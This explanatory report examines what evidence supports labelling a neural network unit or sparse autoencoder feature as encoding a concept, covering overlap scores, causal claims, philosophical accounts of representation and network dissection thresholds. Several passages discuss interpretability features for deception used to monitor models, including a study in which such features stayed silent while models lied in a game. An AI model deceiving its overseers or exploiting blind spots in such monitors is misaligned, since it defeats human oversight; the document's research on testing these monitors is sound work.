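# What evidence should be required before saying a network unit or feature encodes a concept

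## What are units, features and concepts?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of the work consists of naming the network's parts. For example, a researcher who finds a part of an image classifier that responds strongly to photographs of dogs might label it "dog". Researchers have since given more ambitious labels, such as "refusal", "sycophantic praise" and "deception", to parts of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. People use these labels to explain a model's answers, watch for bad behaviour, or try to change the behaviour by turning the labelled part up or down. A label alone doesn't show whether it is correct, so the strength of the evidence for it matters a good deal.

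### Parts of a network that give one number

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a stretch of text, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before and combines them into a new list, using weights set during training. The activation of any part of the network is the number, or list of numbers, that it computes for a given input. A neuron is one position in a layer's list. In many image networks, the same small filter slides over the whole picture, and the grid of activations it produces is called a channel. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a new list of activations at every token.

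A concept may correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons, rather than to a single neuron. For example, if a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4, a direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has an activation of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. One way to find a direction for a chosen concept is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations. If the probe is linear, its learned weights are a direction, but researchers dispute what a successful probe shows about the network.

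"Unit" is the general term for all of these. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as anything that yields one number per input: a neuron, a channel (once its grid is reduced to a single value), a direction, or a feature of the sparse autoencoders described below. This broad definition is convenient because the same checks on a unit's name apply to every kind of unit.

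A label is the word or sentence that a person or a model attaches to a unit to say what it encodes, and a concept is what the label names. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that is recognisable across different contexts. "A dog", "the colour red" and "words of praise" are all concepts. The word "bank" is not, because it can mean a financial institution or a riverside, and each of those meanings is a separate concept. The survey also allows for concepts that a network uses and people have no word for, so a unit could encode something definite even if every short English label for it were wrong. The verb "encodes" is also loose, and can mean anything from a correlation to a part in producing the output.

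### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated things instead of standing for one concept. Units that do this are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. In Inception v1, an older image classifier, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anyone can observe this by looking at the inputs on which a neuron is most active.

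The superposition hypothesis, which would explain the observation, holds that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. Suppose the toy layer stores three concepts in its two neurons using the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The first neuron then responds to the first and second concepts, and the second neuron responds to the second and third. Both neurons are polysemantic because the layer has fewer neurons than concepts. The overlap also causes interference, in which the presence of one concept produces some activation along another's direction. As *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) explains, a network can tolerate this interference as long as each concept is rarely present.

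However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Suppose the toy layer stores only two concepts, along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, so the concepts do not interfere, and there are no more concepts than neurons. The first neuron still responds to both concepts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* states more generally that neurons stay polysemantic whenever the directions do not line up with them. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

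### Sparse autoencoders

If the concepts lie along directions and nobody knows which ones, something has to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features out of a very large set. It works in two steps. An encoder reads the layer's activations and gives every feature a strength, which is zero for nearly all of them. A decoder then adds up the features' directions in proportion to those strengths. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues:

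$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the layer's list of activations for one input, **b** is an offset that is the same for every input, *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the strength of feature *i* on that input, and **d**ᵢ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. The two sides are only approximately equal because the rebuilt activations miss part of the original.

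The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations closely while keeping the total strength of its features small. The penalty on total strength makes the result sparse. In the toy layer with its three directions, suppose an input gives the neurons activations of 3 and 4. The autoencoder could rebuild this as 3 × (1, 0) plus 4 × (0, 1), using two features with a total strength of 7. It could also use 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is one feature with a strength of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has the lower penalty, so training favours it. This doesn't show whether the network itself treats the input as one concept or two.

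Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used up to about 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

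A sparse autoencoder is trained without concept labels such as "bridge", "dog" or "deception". Each feature it learns is a numbered direction, which a person or a language model typically labels afterwards by reading the inputs that activate it most and proposing a description. In what follows, "feature" means one learned unit of a sparse autoencoder, which may turn out to encode nothing that anyone can name. Barez and colleagues use the word only for structures whose activation predicts a concept and also has a causal bearing on it, so their definition includes much of what a test would have to show.

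### One feature, five scores

Checking a unit's label requires a labelled dataset, which is a collection of inputs, each marked to show whether the concept is present. These marks describe the inputs and are separate from the unit's label. Human annotators or another model may mark the inputs. Some researchers instead generate new inputs from instructions and use each instruction as the mark for the input it produced.

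An invented example will serve from here on. A dataset holds 10,000 passages of text, of which 100 involve deception. A sparse autoencoder feature carries the label "deception". It fires on 200 passages, meaning that its activation rises above zero on at least one token, and 80 of those 200 are deceptive. Every passage then falls into one of four cells:

| | Deception present | Deception absent | Total |
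|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature fires | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Feature silent | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The common scores all come from these four numbers:

| Score | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Precision | Share of the firings in which the concept is present | 80 / 200 | 0.40 |
| Recall | Share of the concept's occurrences on which the unit fires | 80 / 100 | 0.80 |
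| Intersection over union (IoU) | Cases with both, divided by cases with at least one | 80 / (80 + 120 + 20) | 0.36 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 80 / (200 + 100) | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | Share of all passages on which unit and concept agree | (80 + 9,780) / 10,000 | 98.6% |

This feature can look reliable or unreliable on the same data, depending on which measure is reported. It is 98.6% accurate and catches four in five deceptive passages, but 120 of its 200 firings, or three in five, are false alarms.

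Accuracy is the most misleading of the five here, because 9,780 of the 9,860 agreements are passages with no deception and no firing. A feature that never fired would score 99.0%, which is higher than this one. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures and found the same weakness: on rare concepts, accuracy hardly changes when someone corrupts the concept's marks. IoU and F1 leave out the 9,780 passages. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank units in the same order, and this feature's IoU of 0.36 and F1 of 0.53 express the same result.

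These values mean little unless we know what chance would produce. If a feature fired on 200 passages at random, we would expect 200 × 100 / 10,000 = 2 joint cases. The example has 80, forty times as many, so the feature has some real connection to deception, and a precision of 0.40 is far from worthless. The random feature would have an IoU of about 0.007 but an accuracy of 97.0%, which is another reason to distrust accuracy.

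Papers use different names for these scores. Some swap precision and recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will fire. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) defines precision as the share of inputs fitting the label on which the neuron fires, which would give the feature above a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.40. Oikarinen and colleagues follow the same convention and call the choice arbitrary. The swap doesn't change IoU, F1 or accuracy. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for roughly the precision in the table and "sensitivity" for recall. In medical statistics, specificity means the share of negative cases that a test correctly identifies as negative, which here would be 9,780 / 9,900, or 98.8%. From here on, this report treats the unit as the detector and the concept as what it should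 detect.

### When the label reads "deception"

Suppose a feature in an image model is labeled "dog" but also fires on wolves. The mistake does little harm when someone uses the feature to sort photographs, because they will easily notice a few wolves among the dogs and correct the label.

A mistaken "deception" label is harder to catch. To mark a passage as deceptive, an annotator has to judge what the speaker believed and wanted others to believe, and when the speaker is the model itself, there may be no agreed way to find out. The 120 false alarms in the example could be crime novels and news reports about fraud, in which case "text about deception" would be a better label. Templeton and colleagues, who found features for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, warned against inferring much from them, because a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without lying.

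People also act on such labels. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic described using features for deception and other worrying concepts to select training transcripts for review. The pipeline had to discard groups of transcripts in which a feature had activated only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. Otherwise, reviewers could have mistaken a story about a liar for dishonesty by the model.

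An inactive feature can also mislead people, probably with worse consequences. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined features from GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, while models lied in a game. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive through most of the lies, so anyone relying on those labels would have thought the models were honest.

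## What can "encodes" mean?

Researchers who write that a unit encodes deception may mean that someone can decode the concept from the layer's activations, that this one unit responds selectively to the concept, or that the network uses the unit to produce its output. They may also mean that the unit represents deception, and can misrepresent it, roughly as a map can get a street wrong. These four claims need different evidence, and a result that refutes one may not refute the others.

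### Four claims and what would refute them

Decodability is the weakest claim. It holds if some classifier that reads the activations predicts the concept on new inputs better than a classifier without access to them. This may be all that a simple monitor needs. The claim is hard to refute, because the failure of one classifier doesn't show that every other would fail. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron whose activation is 1 when only the first of two concepts is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when both or neither are. A linear probe can't account for more than half of the variance in either concept. A probe that also cuts off negative values is wrong about the first concept only when both occur together. If each concept occurs independently on 1% of inputs, that probe accounts for about 99% of the variance in the first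 concept. A decodability claim can therefore be refuted in practice only if it specifies the kind of classifier, as in "a linear probe can read deception from layer 12".

A unit is selective for a concept if it fires when the concept is present and mostly stays silent otherwise. Frequent false alarms or frequent misses rule this out. The invented "deception" feature fails any strict test of selectivity because 120 of its 200 firings are false alarms. Deception is still decodable from it, since a firing raises the probability of deception from 1% to 40%. Concepts can also be perfectly decodable from a layer in which no neuron is selective. In the toy layer with concepts along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), both neurons respond to both concepts, yet a linear probe recovers each concept exactly.

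A network uses a unit for a concept if changing the unit's activity changes the output in the way the concept would lead us to expect. An unchanged output counts against this, unless another part of the network compensated. A probe may be able to decode a concept from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain why with Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes on its activations predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe might have picked up the history of moves from the activations and learned the rules of Othello during its own training, so it could work out the board even if the model never did. One way to tell these cases apart is to change the activations and see which moves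 the model makes.

A probe may succeed even on an untrained network. Shi and colleagues describe a proof that, in suitable networks with random weights, a linear readout can recover whether any two concepts occur together.

Saying that a unit represents deception adds the claim that the unit stands for deception, so its firing on an honest passage can be a mistake. This claim fails if no firing could count as a mistake, or if another concept better fits both the firings and their effects. For example, if raising the unit's activity made the model write about fraud without making it deceive anyone, that would support the rival label "text about deception".

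### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims by the evidence they need, using the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The first rung, association, concerns whether two things occur together. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing one changes the other. The third, counterfactuals, concerns whether a particular past case would have gone differently if one thing about it had been different. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher rung.

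Their running example is refusal. At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, marks whether the model refused each one, and checks whether a layer's activations predict the refusals. Writing *h* for the activations and *y* for refusal, the test is whether

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer represents or computes refusal. An earlier layer might respond to something else, such as alarming vocabulary, and affect both this layer's activations and the refusals by separate routes.

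At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces the activations with a chosen value *h̃*, lets the rest of the network run, and compares

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \quad \text{with} \quad p(y)$$

The *do* marks a value that the researcher set rather than observed. A difference shows that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network might have the same effect. It also doesn't show that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Joshi and colleagues apply the same limit to steering. If adding a direction reliably produces refusals, the direction can be used to control refusal, but it may mix several concepts or be one of many directions that work.

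In the counterfactual version, a researcher takes a single prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and asks what change in the activations would have made the model refuse it. The answer supports a claim about that run only. Joshi and colleagues argue that most experiments described as counterfactual are only interventional, because a true counterfactual also requires a causal model of what stays fixed.

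That seems too strict for claims about raw activations. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed, change one activation and read the new answer, whereas a doctor cannot go back and withhold a treatment from the same patient. But the rerun alone doesn't show whether the model would have refused *if it had recognised the request as harmful*. That requires evidence that the change amounts to recognising harm and nothing else, which is the original problem of what the activations encode.

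### How papers use the word

Joshi and colleagues also checked how well the wording of published claims matches the evidence behind them. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and gave each claim two rungs, one for the method and one for the wording. Their codebook puts "is decodable from" under association and "mediates" under intervention. It puts "encodes", "represents" and "computes" on the top rung, where one of its sample sentences is "This feature represents the concept of deception". They left out one claim that rested on conceptual analysis and scored the other 185:

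| Wording compared with method | Claims | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| No higher | 86 | 46.5% |
| One rung higher | 76 | 41.1% |
| Two rungs higher | 23 | 12.4% |

Of the claims, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%) were worded more strongly than their method supports. A typical one-rung gap was an intervention experiment described as finding "the circuit" for a behaviour. A typical two-rung gap was a successful probe described as showing that a model "encodes" something. For 12 of the 99, the gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb. Counting those as matched lowers the share to 47.0%.

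These figures are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main annotation under human oversight, and seven models, including Opus, then repeated the classifications. Their agreement on which rung a claim's wording belonged to was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, depending on the model.

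Joshi and colleagues are also cautious about the verbs, because many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only "is decodable from", and the codebook gave "may encode" the same rung as "encodes". The survey measures how a reader could take the wording, so they ask people not to cite the gap rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. They also classify the word inconsistently. The checklist they offer to other researchers lists "X encodes Y" under *association*, but their codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung. As a result, a probing paper that uses the verb overclaims by two rungs under the codebook but is calibrated under the checklist. The survey is therefore better evidence that the word is ambiguous than that half the field exaggerates.

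### Six levels, and what identification adds

Shi and colleagues divide the ground more finely, into six levels of claim:

| Level | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the concept better than a stated predictor that ignores the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated kind recovers the concept's value to within a stated error |
| 3. Identification | A method recovers the concept's direction itself from samples of activations |
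| 4. Functional substitution | Replacing the activations with a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour |
| 5. Causal deployment | Intervening on the concept's direction changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of changes that nobody used in constructing it |

"Representation" is the weakest claim here, whereas Joshi and colleagues rank "represents" among the strongest in their codebook. Shi and colleagues add that a level does not necessarily imply the ones below it. For instance, a reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing the computation behind it.

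None of the four claims above corresponds to identification, which is easy to confuse with decodability. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores one concept along (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). If the first concept has strength 3 and the second has strength 5, the neurons have activations of 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6 and 0.8 × 5 = 4. A linear probe with weights 1 and −0.75 recovers the first concept's strength exactly, since 6 − 0.75 × 4 = 3, and it does so for any pair of strengths. The first concept is therefore perfectly decodable, but the probe's weights point along (1, −0.75) rather than (1, 0) because the probe has to cancel the second concept's contribution. Adding the probe's direction to the activations would strengthen the first concept but also weaken the second.

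Identification means finding (1, 0) itself from the activations, without being told which inputs contain the concept. Good reconstruction isn't enough for this, because any two directions that don't lie along the same line can reconstruct every possible pair of activations in this layer. An extra assumption can single out the true pair. If the two concepts rarely occur together, most of the activations will lie along (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.8), and those directions will stand out.

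Sparse autoencoders are much less certain to find the right directions in real networks. Shi and colleagues describe one variant with a guarantee under specific assumptions about the activations. They also describe an analysis in which the best possible autoencoder finds the true directions only under stringent sparsity conditions. Identification would support the claim that a "deception" label names one of the pieces from which the network's activations are built, rather than a mixture assembled by a probe, though later layers might still not use that piece.

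### When a unit can be wrong

Philosophers have tried to state what representation requires beyond correlation. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria as parts of an account, not as a full definition. The activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able, at least in principle, to *misrepresent* the property.

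The last criterion may sound odd, since error is usually a defect. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to kill a frozen computer program, and a unit labeled "harmful request" fires. If the firing makes the model refuse, the network has treated a harmless request as harmful, and we can fairly call that an error. Now suppose the unit fires only on the word "kill" and nothing later in the network depends on it. The unit still correlates with harmful requests, because they contain the word more often than other requests do. But its firing here isn't a mistake, even if a person mistakenly takes it as a sign of harm.

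Some definitions of information alone leave no room for this kind of error. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is certain to be true given the state and some background conditions. By that standard, a unit that fires on harmless requests doesn't carry the information "this is harmful", so it can't carry it falsely.

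Precision counts every false alarm against the label, but a false alarm may also be the network's own mistake. If the network goes on to treat the 120 honest passages in the invented example as deceptive, "deception" could be the right label despite a precision of 0.40. The danger is that people will excuse any false alarm this way.

Harding has a test that limits such excuses. A researcher changes the activations so that probes for the property move towards the true answer, while probes for other properties give roughly the same answers as before. If the model's output improves, the original activations misrepresented the property. Her example is BERT, an early language model from Google, wrongly judging "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that its activations misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation passes the test only if changing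 the activations so that the probes classify the word as a noun makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence. The equivalent test for the chatbot is to lower the unit's activity to its usual level for harmless requests and see whether the model answers the question.

Passing this test doesn't quite settle the label. The unit may instead represent "violent wording", in which case it correctly detected the wording of the frozen-program request, and the network then applied a crude rule. Lowering the unit's activity would produce the same helpful answer under either label. To separate the two labels, a researcher needs to test harmful requests in mild language and harmless ones in violent language. Harding accepts that when two properties are too closely correlated to separate, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. She also treats representation as a matter of degree,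 partly because no experiment can hold every other property fixed.

### Does representation require the possibility of error?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps the requirements of information and use but drops misrepresentation. On this account, an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions. The state carries information about the thing, the system can use that information, and using it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, which means behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. The state also plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody's behaviour towards the ink depends on the map. Yetman leaves open whether such states in a language model would amount to beliefs.

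Yetman argues against the misrepresentation criterion on the grounds that a representation's accuracy doesn't explain whether the system using it succeeds or fails. A driver who consistently reads an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver who uses only highways will do fine with a map that is accurate only for highways. Since the result depends on how the system uses the representation, Yetman sees no need to include misrepresentation among the criteria.

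The maps don't support that conclusion. A map with the side streets wrong misrepresents them, and Harding asks only that such errors be possible, so the example meets her criterion. It is a stronger objection to her test, because correcting the side streets wouldn't help the highway driver, and an error in a network's activations might likewise make no difference to the output on the task at hand. An improved output is evidence of misrepresentation, but an unchanged one doesn't rule it out. Dropping the criterion would also be a problem, because Yetman's four conditions don't distinguish a wrong label from a mistake by the network. Yetman offers the conditions as sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary, so a unit that fails one of them might still represent the concept. They are therefore more useful for accepting a label than for rejecting one.

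The other disagreement is about whether representation should be relative to a task. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, so activations might represent a property for one task and not for another. Yetman objects that this gives up too much explanatory power. A map of Toronto helps explain trips between any two points in the city, not only the trip from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Likewise, a representation in a model should help explain behaviour on every task where the property matters.

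Yetman is right that people expect a label to apply across tasks. Someone who reads "deception" on a unit will assume that it covers lies in a sales chat as well as lies in a game. But Harding's restriction more accurately describes what an experiment has tested. The GemmaScope features that stayed inactive while models lied in a game might be good at identifying written descriptions of betrayal. That would support a label for that task, but their inactivity during the game would still refute the general one. It seems best to treat a general label as a hypothesis that each new task can refute, and to state the tasks on which it has held so far.

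## How much overlap with a labelled concept is enough?

Researchers can measure a unit's selectivity by how much its firings overlap with a concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a standard procedure for image networks. The procedure finds the concept that best matches a unit, scores the match, and accepts the label if the score passes a fixed threshold.

### Network dissection step by step

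The procedure needs images in which someone has already marked the concepts. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into one dataset, Broden, with 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most concepts are marked pixel by pixel, but scene and texture marks cover the whole image. One pixel can carry several marks, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

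The units are channels, whose grids of activations are coarser than the images. For each unit, the method sets a cut-off that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, across every grid position in every image. It then enlarges each grid to the size of the image by interpolation and counts the unit as firing at the pixels whose values reach the cut-off.

Next, the method compares the firing pixels with the marks for each concept and adds up the results over the images:

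$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here *M*ₖ(*x*) is the set of pixels in image *x* where unit *k* fires, and *L*꜀(*x*) is the set of pixels marked with concept *c*. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept.

An IoU of 0.04 means that of every 25 pixels where the unit fires or the concept appears, only one has both. The best units score much higher. In ResNet-152, a deep image classifier, one unit reached 0.293 for trains and another 0.216 for dogs. But a score well above the 0.04 threshold doesn't guarantee an accurate label. In GoogLeNet, another classifier, a unit that scored 0.152 for "dog" also fired on horses, and one that scored 0.144 for "airplane" also fired on white ellipsoids.

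Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. The units came from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and the test covered only units that people had found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Raters saw only each unit's strongest activations, so they couldn't tell how often the concept appeared while the unit was inactive, and their ratings are a weak check for this important kind of false label.

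### Rotating the units

Earlier researchers had reported that single units were no more meaningful than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer, which replaces each unit with a weighted combination of the original units. In a two-unit layer with activations 3 and 4, for example, new units along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) have activations of 5 and 0. The rotation loses no information, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back 3 and 4. If concepts lay along most directions, a rotated layer should have about as many detectors as the original.

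A random rotation of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer cut the number of distinct concepts that had a detector by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and again found fewer detectors in both. They also retrained AlexNet's later layers on rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the rotated layer was about as useful to the network as the original.

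This is good evidence that training had lined up some human concepts with single units. It doesn't show that single units are the best place to look, because they were compared only with random directions, not directions found by searching. It also doesn't show that each unit stands for one concept.

The experiment also showed that judging units by eye can be misleading. Some rotated units looked convincing. The best rotated detector for heads, for example, had highly consistent top images, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original unit.

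### What a threshold of 0.04 lets through

The rotation experiment applies the same threshold to both layers, so its result doesn't depend much on whether 0.04 is the right number. Bau and colleagues also report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This is a reasonable defence of the threshold for comparing networks, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular unit should be labelled "dog".

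A simplified calculation shows what the threshold demands. Suppose that every image has complete marks and that a unit fires on exactly 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers a share *c* of the pixels and the unit fires at random, the expected IoU is about

$$\frac{0.005\,c}{0.005 + c - 0.005\,c}$$

The highest possible IoU is the smaller of 0.005 and *c* divided by the larger, because the best a unit can do is to fire entirely inside the concept or to cover all of it. To exceed 0.04, the unit's precision must be above

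$$\frac{0.04\,(0.005 + c)}{1.04 \times 0.005}$$

| Share of pixels the concept covers | IoU by chance | Highest possible IoU | Precision needed to pass |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 0.003 | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.025 | Impossible |

The threshold is at least eight times the overlap expected by chance in every row of the table, so it does filter out units with no connection to the concept. Chance overlap is somewhat higher than the table suggests, because the method picks the best of 1,197 concepts, some of which appear in as few as ten images. The accuracy required of a unit varies widely with the size of the concept. If a concept covers 0.5% of pixels, a unit can count as a detector even when 92% of its firings are outside the concept. If the concept covers 10%, about four in five firings have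 to be inside it. Above 12.5%, even a unit that never fires outside the concept will fail.

It would make more sense to judge an IoU against both the value expected by chance and the highest value possible for that concept. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of pixels, an IoU of 0.04 is 40% of the maximum for a concept that covers 5% of pixels, but only 4% of the maximum for one that covers 0.5%.

### Images without marks

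Many images have no marks in a given category. A street photograph, for example, may have all its objects outlined but no textures marked. Unlike the calculation above, Bau and colleagues' method therefore scores a texture using only images with at least one texture mark, and it follows the same rule for every other category.

This restriction doesn't raise the ceiling for common concepts. A unit that fires only on the concept fires only in images that the restriction keeps, so dropping the other images changes neither the overlap nor the union. The ceiling is still 0.005 divided by the concept's share of the whole dataset, and a concept that covers 20% of all pixels still can't pass. But if a tenth of all images have texture marks, a texture that covers 20% of the pixels in those images covers 2% of the whole dataset, and its ceiling is 0.25.

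The restriction does not help with colours, because every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names. The average colour covers about 9% of pixels, so a unit's overlap with it cannot exceed 0.055. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of pixels, no unit can meet the threshold for it, however accurately the unit detects that colour.

The restriction makes the test more lenient about false alarms. Human raters described one AlexNet unit as responding to windows, but network dissection labelled it "chequered". If the unit fires on a window in a photograph without texture marks, that doesn't count against "chequered". This is reasonable, because the photograph may contain chequered surfaces that nobody marked. But Broden has only about 6,600 texture images (47 textures, averaging 140 images each), while the average colour appears in more than 59,000. A texture label's score therefore leaves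 out the unit's behaviour on most of the dataset.

Bau and colleagues point out that the vocabulary is another limit. A unit that perfectly detects something absent from Broden will score badly, so a low IoU may only mean that the right concept wasn't among the labels.

### Later refinements

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for richer labels by combining Broden concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their search starts with single concepts, adds one more at each step, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU. For 512 units of the classifier ResNet-18, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

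A wrong label can pass the threshold. Network dissection labelled one of those units "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. Formulas that added baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds while excluding football fields reached 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten, so the unit evidently responds to sports fields in general. Another unit, described by the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", turned out to detect vertical rails, for which Broden has no concept. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged 69% to have learned a meaningful combination and 31% to be polysemantic.

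A higher IoU alone doesn't show that a longer formula is right. The best formula of up to ten concepts can hardly score lower than the best single concept, because the search includes single concepts, and the extra terms can fit chance patterns in the dataset. Testing the formula on new images would help detect this. The search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this problem by computing formulas that are guaranteed to be optimal.

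The cut-off matters as much as the label. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) reported the precision and recall (under different names) of network dissection's labels on ResNet-18. With the usual cut-off, which keeps the strongest 0.5% of activations, precision averaged 0.14 and recall 0.15, so about 86% of that activity fell outside the labelled concept.

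They then divided each unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and found a separate formula for each. The weakest range had the highest mean IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest. Yet 93% of the labels for the weakest range were of a generic kind, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and untrained networks produced the same kind of label. The high scores are less surprising once we calculate what chance would give. If a unit fires on 34% of pixels and a label covers 54%, the expected IoU is 0.26 even if the two are unrelated. A threshold of 0.04 would accept that label easily, so the number means nothing without the 0.5% cut-off that goes with it. (What weak activations contain is a separate problem, to which a later section returns.)

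Scores also depend on who or what annotates the images. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), the mean IoU for one range of activations was 0.077 with human annotations and between 0.189 and 0.269 with annotations from four models. A threshold chosen for one set of annotations therefore can't be assumed to work for another.

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured false alarms, or how often a labelled neuron fires on images that don't contain its concept. A "buffet" neuron fired on 84% of buffet images and 33% of others. A "central reservation" neuron fired on 96% of images showing a central reservation (the strip that divides a road) and 85% of others. False alarms were rarer at higher cut-offs. Only 12% of non-buffet images pushed the "buffet" neuron above 20% of its maximum activation.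 Requiring several neurons to fire together also helped. One "skyscraper" neuron fired on 55% of images without skyscrapers, but it and two others fired together on only 29% of those images, and still did so on 95% of images with skyscrapers.

The 12% is a false-positive rate, the share of images without buffets in which the neuron detects one. Dalal and colleagues call such rates error margins and mistakenly interpret the 12% as the chance that a detected buffet is not a buffet. That chance also depends on how common buffets are. If 100 of 10,000 images show buffets, the neuron will make about 1,225 false detections and at most 100 correct ones, so at least 92% of its detections will be wrong. The false-positive rate was 12% on images from a Google search but 26% on a collection of annotated scenes.

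### One framework for 19 studies

Researchers have scored labels in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that the evaluations in 19 studies have the same structure. Each uses two lists with one entry per input. The first gives the unit's activations, and the second gives whether the concept is present, as a yes-or-no mark or a probability. A score measures how well the lists agree.

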